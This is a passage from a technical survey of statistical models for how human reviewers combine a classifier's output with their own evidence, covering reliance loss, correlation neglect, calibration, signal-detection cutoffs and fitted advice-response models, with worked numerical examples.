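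Bhatt and colleagues propose instead to learn about each person as they work. Their tool, Modiste, chooses for each case whether to show the person a model's prediction, another form of support or nothing. After each decision, it updates its estimate of how often that person errs on similar cases under each option. When the only options are the model's prediction and nothing, Modiste is a routing rule like d(x), except that it chooses between h0 and h1 for the same person. They tested it with 80 people on image and multiple-choice tasks, where the correct answer was available immediately. A hospital that waits months for a biopsy or follow-up scan would update its estimates much more slowly, and it would have to observe h1 to use the method.

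## Models in which the reviewer infers the answer from two sources of evidence

In a decision-theoretic model, the reviewer has some evidence about the label, the model output is further evidence, and h1 is the decision the reviewer makes after weighing both. Combination rules start later, from two finished answers or two probabilities. With the decision-theoretic model, a researcher can calculate the best possible decisions given that evidence and then measure how far real reviewers fall short of them.

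### Why more evidence can't hurt an ideal reviewer

An ideal reviewer uses the evidence in whatever way gives the lowest risk. Without the model, this reviewer picks the best rule that depends on x and u. With the model, the rule may also depend on the display a, but it doesn't have to. Every unaided rule is therefore also available as an aided rule that ignores the display, and the best aided rule can't have a higher risk than the best unaided one:

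min R(h1) ≤ min R(h0)

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved more generally that one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision problem if and only if someone with the first could reproduce the second by discarding or scrambling information. Hiding the display discards information, so it can never help an ideal reviewer.

The argument is short, but it needs several premises:

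- The reviewer knows how the label, their own evidence and the output go together across the population. Amin and colleagues point out that this includes knowing when the reviewer and the model tend to agree and which of them is more likely to be right, and that people rarely know anything like this.
- The reviewer minimises the same costs, c0 and c1, that define the risk. A doctor who expects to be blamed for overruling the software has another cost to think about.
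- Ignoring the display is free and leaves u unchanged. This fails if a flag makes a radiologist stop searching early.
- Only average risk matters. The output can still mislead an ideal reviewer on a particular case.

Under the first premise, an ideal reviewer already has the joint knowledge that Peng and colleagues' fixed rules don't use, so their theorem doesn't apply to that reviewer.

Real reviewers can do worse with the output than without it. Amin and colleagues divide its effect into two parts:

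risk of the best unaided rule − R(h1) = value of the output to an ideal reviewer − cost of misusing it

If the reviewer reports a probability and the loss is squared error, the paper proves that the loss from misuse is the average squared gap between the reviewer's probability and the ideal one. A reviewer who says 0.9 when all the evidence together supports 0.6 adds 0.09 to the loss on that case. The subtraction also works for yes-or-no decisions, but there a distorted belief adds to the loss only if it changes the decision.

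The baseline on the left side is the best unaided rule, which may be better than the reviewer's actual h0. A pairing can therefore show augmentation in an experiment even when the loss from misuse exceeds the value of the output.

### A baseline and a benchmark for experiments

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* uses an ideal decision-maker to diagnose what goes wrong in experiments. This decision-maker sees the case, the reviewer's unaided decision and the model's verdict, and must pick one of the two answers. The framework counts payoffs, but it translates directly into risk:

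- The baseline is the lower of R(h0) and R(m), so complementarity means beating the baseline.
- The benchmark is the lowest risk that the ideal decision-maker can achieve by picking between the two answers case by case.
- The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the final decision follows the model. Cases where the reviewer and the model agree don't count.
- The constrained benchmark is the lowest risk for an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the model in the same share of disagreements as the real reviewer does.

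The real reviewer's shortfall has two parts. Reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, caused by following the model too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and R(h1), caused by following the model on the wrong cases. The framework divides both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, so if they add up to 1, the reviewer matched the baseline.

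In a hypothetical example, a reviewer and a model disagree on 100 scans. The image is blurred in 60 of them, and the model is right on 75% of those. The patient's history matters in the other 40, and the reviewer is right on 75% of those.

| Rule for settling disagreements | Follows model on blurred scans | Follows model on history cases | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the reviewer's answer | 0 | 0 | 45 |
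| Always take the model's answer (baseline) | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| Benchmark | 60 | 0 | 75 |
| Constrained benchmark | 40 | 0 | 65 |
| Real reviewer | 24 | 16 | 49 |

The real reviewer follows the model in 40% of disagreements, while the benchmark reviewer follows it in 60%. The reliance loss is (75 − 65) / 20 = 0.5, and the discrimination loss is (65 − 49) / 20 = 0.8.

The two losses need different remedies. If the reviewer followed the model in 60% of both groups, the reliance level would be ideal, but the number right would rise only from 49 to 51. If the reviewer still followed the model 40 times but only on blurred scans, the number right would rise to 65. Telling the reviewer which scans the model handles well would therefore help much more than a campaign to increase trust.

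The paper applies the framework to three experiments from 2019 to 2021, all using models that are now old. In one, people answered law-school admission questions and followed the model more often than they should have. The original researchers suspected that this over-reliance was why explanations hadn't helped, but the reanalysis found very little reliance loss. Most of the shortfall came from following the model on the wrong questions. In the second, on fake hotel reviews, the model was much better than the participants, so the benchmark was barely above the baseline and no display could have produced much complementarity. In the third, on predicting re-arrest, people did better when they reported a probability than when they answered yes or no.

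By contrast, the radiologists in the knee MRI study that Campagner and colleagues tabulate lost much more by following the model too rarely than by following it in the wrong cases. They followed it in only 67 of 507 disagreements. The ceiling of 94.6% calculated earlier corresponds to 1,465 right decisions out of 1,548. A reviewer who followed the model in exactly 67 disagreements, and chose them perfectly, would have got 1,248 right. The model alone got 1,242 right, and the radiologists aided by it got 1,196. The reliance loss is therefore 0.97 and the discrimination loss is 0.23.

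That ceiling is too high, and the same problem arises whenever every case in a dataset is unique. An ideal decision-maker calculated from the dataset then predicts every outcome correctly, including outcomes that were partly luck. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* treats this decision-maker's performance as an upper bound. For a lower bound, it groups similar cases and checks the result on held-out data. With the MRI counts alone, we can only calculate the upper bound, and a more realistic benchmark could change the split between the two losses.

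### What the benchmark leaves out

Limiting the ideal decision-maker to two finished answers has a further drawback, and an example from Amin and colleagues shows how large it can be. A disease affects 0.1% of people. The doctor and the model each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their flags are conditionally independent. If one source flags a person and the other's answer is unknown, the person has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the person, the chance is 83.1%.

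If both kinds of error are equally bad, neither the doctor nor the model should answer 1 based on their own flag alone, because the probability of disease given one flag is only 6.5%, far below one half. Each would therefore always answer 0 and miss all 1,000 cases among a million people, and choosing between their answers wouldn't help. But a doctor who weighs the two flags together can answer 1 whenever both are present. This finds 490 of the cases and adds about 100 false alarms, so total errors fall from 1,000 to about 610.

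A reviewer who can weigh evidence may therefore do better than the benchmark. Besides their first answer, real reviewers know how sure they were of it, and they still have u. They can also reject an answer that they and the model share, as the clinicians in the ulcerative colitis study often did. The benchmark better fits a pipeline in which software, or a second person who sees only the two answers, makes the final choice.

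### Evidence that overlaps

The two flags in that example rest on unrelated evidence. More often, the reviewer and the model look at much of the same evidence, such as a single scan. A reviewer who forgets this will treat the model's agreement as independent confirmation and count the shared evidence twice. Economists call this correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out how it affects accuracy when half of all cases are positive and both kinds of error count equally.

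These models measure evidence by its log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the evidence's probability when the label is 1 to its probability when the label is 0. A positive value favours 1 and a negative value favours 0. Let ℓ_H be the log-likelihood ratio of the reviewer's evidence and ℓ_A that of the classifier's. When half of the cases are positive, a calibrated score s corresponds to ℓ_A = log(s / (1 − s)), so a score of 0.5 gives 0 and a score of 0.8 gives about 1.39.

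Five quantities describe the pairing:

- Capability, τ_H for the reviewer and τ_A for the model, measures how informative each one's evidence is. On positive cases, ℓ_H has a normal distribution with mean τ_H and variance 2τ_H. On negative cases the mean is −τ_H. The same holds for ℓ_A and τ_A.
- Overlap, λ, is the share of the model's evidence that the reviewer already has. It is 0 under conditional independence.
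- Awareness, α, runs from 0 to 1. The reviewer believes that the overlap is α · λ.
- Trust, β, multiplies the weight that the reviewer gives the model's evidence. At 1 the model's evidence gets its full weight.

A source used alone answers 1 when its log-likelihood ratio is positive. Its accuracy is Φ(√(τ / 2)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The aided reviewer answers 1 when w_H · ℓ_H + w_A · ℓ_A is positive. The weights are

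w_H = (τ_H − αλτ_A) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

w_A = β · τ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

On positive cases, the weighted sum has a mean of w_Hτ_H + w_Aτ_A. The aided reviewer is right when the sum has the correct sign, which happens with probability

Φ( (w_Hτ_H + w_Aτ_A) / √(2(w_H²τ_H + w_A²τ_A + 2w_Hw_Aλτ_A)) )

The last term under the square root accounts for overlap. Overlap makes the sum more variable because shared evidence that misleads the reviewer also misleads the model.

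The ideal reviewer has α = β = 1. A reviewer with α = 0 and β = 1 gives both log-likelihood ratios a weight of 1 and so adds them.

Kong and colleagues treat trust, β, as a reviewer's habit of discounting or exaggerating the AI's score, rather than an opinion about how good the AI is. They explain that a calibrated score already takes the AI's quality into account. A reviewer who thinks the AI is poor should expect few scores near 0 or 1, but has no reason to discount a score of 0.8 when it appears.

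### A worked example

A reviewer with a capability of 2 is right 84.1% of the time when working alone. The table shows this reviewer's accuracy with each of three models, at full trust.

| Model's capability | Model alone | Aided, no overlap | Aided, overlap 0.9, ideal reviewer | Aided, overlap 0.9, reviewer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62.4% | 85.3% | 84.1% | 83.5% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 86.8% | 84.2% | 83.1% |
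| 2 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 84.8% | 84.8% |

Without overlap the two capabilities add up, so a reviewer of capability 2 and a model of capability 0.5 are together as accurate as a single source of capability 2.5. With an overlap of 0.9, the reviewer already has 0.45 of the model's 0.5, so an ideal reviewer gains only the remaining 0.05, which is almost nothing. A reviewer who ignores the overlap counts the 0.45 twice and becomes less accurate than they are alone.

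A more capable model can reduce the accuracy of the reviewer who ignores the overlap, because the reviewer counts more evidence twice. This reviewer's accuracy falls from 83.5% to 83.1% as the model's capability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and is lowest at a capability of about 0.57. The reviewer does better with the model than alone only when the model's capability exceeds 1.6, which corresponds to 81.4% accuracy. Above a capability of about 2.15, or 85.0% accuracy, the model alone does better than the pair. Complementarity therefore occurs only when the model's accuracy is between 81.4% and 85.0%.

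The harm in this example is small, at most about 1.4 percentage points at full trust, even with complete overlap. Overlap does more harm by reducing how much the model can help. With a model of capability 2, the aided reviewer is 92.1% accurate without overlap but only 84.8% with an overlap of 0.9, even if they weigh the evidence perfectly. Kong and colleagues conclude that designers should train models to supply what reviewers lack, even if this doesn't make the models any more accurate.

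In the last row, ignoring the overlap does not change the reviewer's decisions. A yes-or-no decision depends only on the ratio of the two weights, and when the capabilities are equal, an ideal reviewer also weights the two sources equally. The reviewer who ignores the overlap is still too confident, which would matter if they had to report a probability.

Because only the ratio of the two weights matters, distrusting the model can also compensate for ignoring overlap. With a model of capability 0.5 and an overlap of 0.9, the ideal reviewer's weight on the model is about 13% of the weight on their own evidence. A reviewer who ignores overlap but discounts the model's reports to 13% of their full weight makes the same decisions as the ideal reviewer. Training this reviewer to trust the model fully would lower their accuracy from 84.2% to 83.1%.

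When a reviewer goes wrong, we can't tell from decisions made with a single model whether they overlook the overlap or trust the model too much. Kong and colleagues therefore compare the decisions the same group of people make with two models whose overlaps differ. Only a reviewer who is aware of the overlap will weight the two models differently.

### Estimates from ChatBench

Kong and colleagues tried this on data from ChatBench, an online experiment in which paid workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. The analysis uses 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

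| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 1,160 | 1,039 |
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Worker with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Final answer right, AI wrong | 51 | 74 |
| Final answer wrong, AI right | 89 | 66 |

Across both models, the workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% before they saw the AI's response to 82.4% afterwards. With GPT-4o, the result is augmentation without complementarity. With Llama, the aided workers got only 8 more answers right than the model did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

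The main estimate of trust is 0.285, meaning that workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of its full weight. A different method gave 0.254. Kong and colleagues read this as strong undertrust, but the low estimate may partly reflect workers' skill at spotting the AI's mistakes. They measure the AI's evidence by its accuracy on each question over about 50 attempts, rather than by a score that the workers saw, and estimate how steeply the workers' final accuracy rises with it. A worker who copied every response would be right about as often as the AI on each question, which gives a weight close to 1. A worker who distrusted the AI would have a lower weight, but so would a worker who was good at spotting its mistakes, because their accuracy would drop less on the questions the AI usually gets wrong.

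The estimates of overlap and awareness are much less certain:

| | Inferred from workers' behaviour | Measured across questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with GPT-4o | 0.478 | 0.071 |
| Overlap with Llama-3.1-8b | 0.365 | 0.127 |
| Awareness | 0.315 | 1 |

The two methods give different answers even about which AI overlaps more with the workers. The first also gives an impossible result for GPT-4o. In the Gaussian model, the correlation between ℓ_H and ℓ_A among cases with the same label is λ√(τ_A / τ_H). With the paper's capability estimates of about 2.0 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for the workers, an overlap of 0.478 implies a correlation of about 1.1, above the maximum of 1. Kong and colleagues prefer the measurement across questions and acknowledge that the data hardly constrain the estimate of awareness. They reject complete neglect of the overlap, but ChatBench provides little evidence about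 how common partial neglect is.

A simulation gives more direct evidence on trust. When a worker's first answer differed from the AI's, a simple rule picked the one more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, and the workers did in 70%. The rule was right 87.7% of the time, 2.6 percentage points more often than the workers, so they probably did follow GPT-4o too rarely. But with Llama, the rule was right 1.4 points less often than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers could read the AI's response and judge its reasoning, which the rule couldn't. A model that reduces each source to one number also leaves out the evidence in the AI's reasoning.

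### When a calibrated score is hard to use

An ideal reviewer can use any display, however odd the relation between its contents and the label. People are more likely to assume that a higher score always raises the probability that the answer is 1. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) ask whether a calibrated score is enough for a reviewer who makes this assumption. They call this reviewer rational but require only monotonicity, meaning that if the reviewer would answer 1 at some level of their own belief and some score, they would still answer 1 if either were higher.

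They prove that a calibrated score may not be enough. In some populations, every monotone rule has a higher risk than the best rule, even though the score is calibrated and the label is more often 1 when the reviewer's own belief is high. Here is a small invented population in which this happens:

| Reviewer's belief | Score | Cases | Positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 30 | 6 |
| Low | 0.6 | 30 | 22 |
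| High | 0.4 | 20 | 14 |
| High | 0.6 | 20 | 8 |

The score is calibrated, since 20 of the 50 cases with a score of 0.4 are positive and 30 of the 50 with a score of 0.6 are positive. The reviewer's belief is also informative, since 47% of the low-belief cases are positive, compared with 55% of the high-belief ones. But when the reviewer's belief is high, a higher score makes a positive label less likely. The best rule is to answer 0 when belief and score are both low or both high, and 1 otherwise, which is correct in 72 of the 100 cases. The best monotone rule is to answer 1 unless both are low, which is correct in 68.

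The problem, as in Peng and colleagues' theorem, is that calibration holds only on average over the other source. Peng and colleagues require one rule that is safe in every population, while Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez let the reviewer choose the best monotone rule for a known population.

Their remedy is a property they call human-alignment. The score is aligned if the chance that the label is 1 never falls when the score and the reviewer's belief each rise or stay the same. Some monotone rule is then as good as any other rule based on the score and the belief. If alignment holds up to a small error ε, the risk of some monotone rule exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most ε · (c1 + 1.5 · c0).

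Designers can achieve alignment by calibrating the score separately at each level of the reviewer's belief, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the four rows would then show scores of 0.20, 0.73, 0.70 and 0.40. A reviewer who answers 1 whenever the score is above one half gets 72 right, the most achievable. However, this method requires the reviewer to record a belief before seeing the score, because the displayed score depends on that belief.

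Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined 15,063 predictions that 471 people had made in four tasks for an earlier study. Participants raised their confidence more when the score was higher, whatever they had believed before, which fits the assumption of monotonicity. The scores were nearly aligned only in the task of identifying US cities from photographs. They were least aligned in predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000. In that task, the share of positives was 30 percentage points lower in one group of predictions than in another, even though neither the participants nor the model had been more confident in the second group.

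Identifying cities was also the only task in which the aided participants did better than the model at separating positive cases from negative ones. This is weak evidence that alignment was the reason, because there were only four tasks, which differed in many other ways. The researchers also advise caution. They later ran a human-subject study, published in 2025, in which closer alignment was again associated with better decisions.

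Even when a good monotone rule exists, the reviewer has to find it. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how hard this is for a reviewer who learns from experience. The paper measures regret, the total shortfall over T cases compared with always using the best rule. If the reviewer has three levels of belief and the model has 100 possible scores, there are 300 combinations. Without alignment, each combination may need its own answer, and for any learning method there is a population in which regret grows at least in proportion to √(3 · 100 · T).

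Under perfect alignment, the best rule has one cutoff for each level of belief. The reviewer answers 1 when the score is above the cutoff, which is where the chance of a positive label passes c0 / (c0 + c1). A simple algorithm then has only three cutoffs to learn, and its regret is at most proportional to √(3 · T · log T), regardless of the number of possible scores. In tests on data from two human-subject studies, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that did not, even though the alignment was imperfect, provided that a weaker form of it held.

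These results concern algorithms, and people may learn more slowly or differently. The learner also finds out the correct label after every case, whatever it decided. A bank can't learn this way if it never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans.

### Reviewers who aren't Bayesian

Few reviewers calculate log-likelihood ratios, and they rarely know the joint distribution of their own evidence and the model's. Critics can fairly object that the theory doesn't describe anyone. The usual reply is that the theory is meant as a benchmark for how much reviewers could achieve with the available evidence. A better display or better training might close the gap between that benchmark and h1.

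I find this reply persuasive for reliance loss and discrimination loss, because researchers can calculate both from recorded decisions and labels without assuming anything about how the reviewer thinks.

It works less well for awareness and trust. Those two numbers are meant to explain why a reviewer falls short, but the explanation is only as reliable as the assumption that reviewers weigh evidence as the formula requires. The ChatBench estimates show how hard that assumption is to check.

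A reviewer can also reason well and still fall short of the benchmark. Even a perfect reasoner would do so if they never learned the correct labels, because they couldn't discover which cases the model handles well. Better feedback would then help more than advice about trust. If the reviewer has no useful evidence of their own, the best use of the two sources is to follow the model. Tests for private information are designed to detect whether the reviewer has such evidence.

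The benchmark describes only the best that reviewers could do with a new display, so it can't predict what they will do. To predict that, a designer has to fit h1 to people's actual responses, for example using a rule with two cutoffs on the score, even if the fitted rule is far from ideal.

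## Models fitted to how people respond to advice

A designer can also estimate h1 by assuming a form for it with a few unknown parameters and choosing the values that best match decisions people have already made with advice. The fitted model can then predict what people will do on new cases. With a good model, the designer would not have to measure h1 again whenever the threshold t changes, because the model would predict the reviewer's response to verdicts that nobody has yet displayed.

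### One reviewer with two cutoffs

The oldest of these models come from research on alarms. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automated subsystem monitors a process and a human operator responds to its alerts. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) credit the version that later researchers mostly use to Robinson and Sorkin (1985).

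In that version, a single number, e, summarizes all the reviewer's evidence about a case. It is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is d/2 on positive cases and −d/2 on negative cases. The distance d between the two means is the reviewer's discriminability, which psychologists write as d′. This is the Gaussian model of the previous section on a different scale, with ℓ_H = d · e and τ_H = d²/2.

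The verdict doesn't change d. It only changes how much evidence the reviewer demands before answering 1:

h1(x, u, m) = 1 if e > k_m, and 0 otherwise

The reviewer uses the cutoff k_1 when the model's verdict is 1 and k_0 when it is 0. A reviewer who ignores the model has k_1 = k_0, and one who trusts it at all has k_1 < k_0.

To find the best cutoffs, start from the odds that the label is 1. Bayes' theorem gives them as a product of three ratios, for the mix of cases, the verdict and the reviewer's evidence:

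P(y=1 | e, m) / P(y=0 | e, m) = [p / (1 − p)] · [P(m | y=1) / P(m | y=0)] · exp(d · e)

Answering 1 has the lower expected cost when these odds exceed c0 / c1. Solving for e gives

k_m = (1/d) · log( (c0 / c1) · ((1 − p) / p) · P(m | y=0) / P(m | y=1) )

The last ratio is (1 − specificity) / sensitivity when the verdict is 1, and specificity / (1 − sensitivity) when the verdict is 0.

Multiplying the ratios this way requires conditional independence. If the model raises false alarms on the same scans that look suspicious to the radiologist, the formula overstates how much the model's verdict adds.

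### The 1,000 cases again

The unaided reviewer in the invented example has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. On a standard normal curve, 80% of the area lies below 0.84 and 90% below 1.28, so d = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. Of the 300 cases the model labels 1, 180 are positive and 120 are negative. Of the 700 it labels 0, 20 are positive and 680 are negative. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the best cutoffs are log(120/180) / 2.12 = −0.19 when the label is 1 and log(680/20) / 2.12 = 1.66 when it is 0.

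| Reviewer | k_1 | k_0 | Misses | False alarms | Errors (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, as in the example | 0.22 | 0.22 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Best single cutoff | 0.65 | 0.65 | 68 | 35 | 103 |
| Aided, as in the example | −0.19 | 0.40 | 24 | 72 | 96 |
| Halfway from unaided to best pair | 0.01 | 0.94 | 36 | 32 | 68 |
| Best pair | −0.19 | 1.66 | 33 | 25 | 59 |

The best pair of cutoffs reduces errors from 120 to about 59, but not all of that reduction comes from the verdict. The unaided reviewer's cutoff of 0.22 would be the best single cutoff if a miss were about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. When the two are equally bad, this reviewer could make 17 fewer errors without any model by requiring more evidence.

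Only one pair of cutoffs reproduces the 24 misses and 72 false alarms of the example's aided reviewer. This reviewer responds perfectly to verdicts of 1 and hardly at all to verdicts of 0. As a result, about 49 of the 72 false alarms fall on cases the model labelled 0. The best cutoff would leave about 2 of those 49 but add 9 misses. If a miss counts as five false alarms, the best cutoffs become −0.95 and 0.90, and the weighted total is about 135, compared with this reviewer's 192.

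These gains shrink quickly when the model's evidence overlaps with the reviewer's. Suppose the model's verdict also comes from normally distributed evidence, and that among cases with the same label, this evidence has a correlation of 0.5 with the reviewer's. The cutoffs −0.19 and 1.66 would then produce about 89 errors instead of 59, and almost all of the extra errors would be false alarms that the reviewer and the model share.

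### How far people move their cutoffs

Bartlett and McCarley tested the model on 113 people in three experiments. Participants judged whether an image made of random dots was mostly orange or mostly blue, sometimes alone and sometimes after seeing a simulated aid's verdict. They knew the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned the correct answer after every image.

Averaged over the two kinds of image, participants were correct about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. This is augmentation without complementarity, because the aid improved their accuracy but they would have reached 93% by copying it. The fitted cutoffs averaged −0.54 after one verdict and 0.60 after the other, while the best cutoffs were −1.19 and 1.19, so participants shifted their cutoffs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

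In two of the three experiments, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence as a number. An ideal reviewer would have gained a lot from that number, but these participants did no better than those who saw only the verdict. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley later varied how the aid presented its judgements and found no effect on how people used them. A fitted model of h1 may therefore be able to leave out some of the information on the screen, even though an ideal reviewer would use all of it.

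It's tempting to read a shift in cutoffs as evidence that people really set two cutoffs. But anyone who tends to agree with the aid, for whatever reason, will seem to demand less evidence for the answer it gave. Bartlett and McCarley therefore fitted a rival model, in which the participant settles each disagreement by following the aid with a fixed probability r:

h1 = (1 − r) · h0 + r · m

The two models fitted the data equally well but make different predictions about strong evidence. With two cutoffs, a reviewer overrides the aid mainly when their own evidence is clear, whereas with a fixed r they are equally likely to override it whether they find the case obvious or baffling. Bartlett and McCarley lean towards two cutoffs because the fixed-r model fits only if r is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 across people, which they find implausible. An experiment that varied the strength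 of the evidence would be more convincing.

Setting r equal to the aid's accuracy, 0.93, came closest to predicting how well aided participants could tell the two kinds of image apart. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use this rule to roughly forecast performance before anyone has tried the aid. I would be wary of it outside the conditions they tested, where the aid was better than the people. In the invented example, the model makes more errors than the reviewer, and setting r to the model's accuracy of 0.86 predicts 137 errors, 17 more than the reviewer makes alone. A reviewer who learned how often the model was wrong would probably follow it less often than that. In the experiment, the rule also failed to match the participants' cutoffs, though it roughly matched their overall performance.

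### Weights on the evidence

The two-cutoff model describes how a verdict shifts decisions, without explaining the shift. Rastogi and colleagues instead start from Bayes' theorem and let people give each ingredient too much or too little weight. For equal costs, their reviewer answers 1 when

b_H · ℓ_H + b_A · ℓ_A + b_P · log(p / (1 − p)) > 0

An ideal reviewer with conditionally independent evidence has all three weights equal to 1. Anchoring, in which people start from the model's answer and adjust too little, corresponds to b_A above 1. Confirmation bias, in which the reviewer gives too much weight to what they believed beforehand, corresponds to b_P above 1. The weight b_A has the same role as trust, β, in Kong and colleagues' model.

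Decisions alone don't determine these weights, since doubling all three leaves every decision unchanged. If b_H is set to 1 in the invented example, the aided reviewer's two cutoffs correspond to b_A = 0.32 and b_P = 0.12. These values could mean that the reviewer underweights the verdict and almost ignores how rare positive cases are. The decisions would be identical if the reviewer took full account of that rarity but treated a miss as 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm. A designer who wants to correct the reviewer needs to know which explanation is right, because reminding people of the base rate would not help a doctor who is deliberately avoiding misses.

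Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment tested a prediction about anchoring but did not estimate the weights. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, showed them a model's verdict on each student, and gave them 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each decision. In eight of the 36 trials, the model had classified the student correctly but the researchers showed the opposite verdict. Participants rejected these false verdicts 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other trials, they disagreed with the model about 10% of the time, however long they had.

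Rastogi and colleagues conclude that more time reduces anchoring, which would mean a lower b_A. But people with 25 seconds may instead have read more of the student's profile, which would make ℓ_H more informative and leave b_A unchanged. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because every test trial displayed a verdict. A group working alone under the same time limits would have shown how much extra time by itself improves accuracy.

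### Advice as a nudge

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, did fit their model to individual people and test its predictions. They describe an unaided reviewer by a list of weights w, one for each feature of the case. The reviewer adds up the weighted features, w · x, and the logistic function σ turns the total into a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Advice changes the weights. If the display shows the verdict m and the model's confidence κ, which is the larger of s and 1 − s, then

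h1(x, m, κ) = 1 if the average of σ( (w + (2m − 1) · κ · δ) · x ) exceeds 1/2, and 0 otherwise

The factor 2m − 1 is 1 for a verdict of 1 and −1 for a verdict of 0. The numbers in δ measure how strongly advice influences this person. They are all positive for someone inclined to trust the model and all negative for someone inclined to go against it. The average runs over the range of weights w found among people who worked alone.

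Li and colleagues wrote similar equations for two other displays. When people answer first and then see the verdict, one δ applies if the verdict matches their answer and another if it doesn't. When people see an explanation without a verdict, a single number measures how far their attention shifts to the highlighted features.

The data came from 202 online workers who used six facts about each patient, such as age and blood sugar, to judge whether the patient had diabetes. Of these workers, 53 worked alone, and their decisions supplied the weights w. The others worked with a model that was 87% accurate. For each of them, Li and colleagues fitted δ to half of the person's 30 decisions and predicted the other half. The table shows the share of those predictions that the nudge model got right, next to the share for the best standard machine-learning method they tried.

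| Display | Nudge model | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence shown at once | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Own answer first, then the verdict | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| Explanation without a verdict | 71.5% | 72.8% |

The nudge model has a clear advantage only in the first row. It also performed better than logistic regression when there were few decisions to learn from, because it already includes a model of how people judge these patients without advice. The comparison omits some very simple rules, such as predicting that people always accept the classifier's verdict or always keep their first answer. These rules might do quite well, since the classifier is 87% accurate and people often agree with it.

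Predicting 80% of individual decisions correctly also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of risk. In the invented example, the reviewer makes 24 fewer errors with the classifier than without it. A fitted model that was wrong about 200 of the 1,000 decisions could still estimate that difference well if its mistakes cancelled out, but if most of them went in one direction, it could make augmentation look like impairment. Checking the predicted numbers of misses and false alarms is a more direct test of an estimate of R(h1).

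The equation also has some odd consequences. Its features run from 0 to 1, so advice barely moves the reviewer on a patient whose features are all near 0, however confident the classifier is. A verdict at 50% confidence, no better than a coin flip, still moves the reviewer half as much as a verdict at 100%. The equation depends only on x and the display, so it leaves out u. If a doctor overrules a verdict because of something the patient said, the override can only appear in the fit as noise or distrust.

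### Inferring a decision nobody recorded

Many systems show the verdict as soon as the case opens, so nobody learns what the reviewer would have decided alone. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, estimate it from other cases. Each participant classifies some images alone and others with the model's output on the screen. The unaided answers reveal how skilled each person is and how hard each image is, and together these give the probability θ that a given person would get a given image right alone:

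log(θ / (1 − θ)) = (image's discrimination) · (person's ability) − (image's difficulty)

An image with high discrimination separates skilled people from unskilled ones. With two labels, h0 is θ on a positive case and 1 − θ on a negative one. The aided rule then has the same form as Bartlett and McCarley's rival model, h1 = (1 − r) · h0 + r · m, except that r can take a separate value for each combination of three levels of human confidence, four levels of model confidence and three models.

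The chance of switching after a disagreement, r, differs from the chance of accepting the verdict, which the first section called g. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses g. In its model, the reviewer takes advice with a set probability, and the machine uses that probability to decide when to give advice.

Tejeda and colleagues fitted the model to 60 people who sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as cars and bears. They then ran a second experiment in which 75 people answered before seeing the classifier's output, so that switching could be observed directly. The inferred and observed patterns of switching were similar, though not identical in size. In both, people switched more often when they were unsure, when the classifier was confident and when the classifier was more accurate overall. They also report that the fitted model generalises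 to trials left out of the fitting.

This is the best validation in this section because it compares a hidden quantity with a direct observation of the same behaviour. Estimating r will be harder where there are only two labels and people are good at the task. If a reviewer would say 1 with probability 0.9 and the verdict is 1, an aided rate of 0.95 implies r = 0.5 and an aided rate of 0.93 implies r = 0.3. Telling those two rates apart takes many decisions. The model also assumes that people never abandon an answer the classifier shares, but the clinicians in the ulcerative colitis study sometimes did.

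### Whether the numbers carry over

The reason to fit h1 is that it can then predict decisions under outputs that reviewers haven't yet seen. The evidence for this is narrow. Li and colleagues predicted new decisions by the same people, on the same task, with the same model and display. Tejeda and colleagues tested their predictions on left-out trials from the same experiment. Neither test shows whether the predictions would hold if a hospital bought a better classifier or moved the software to another department.

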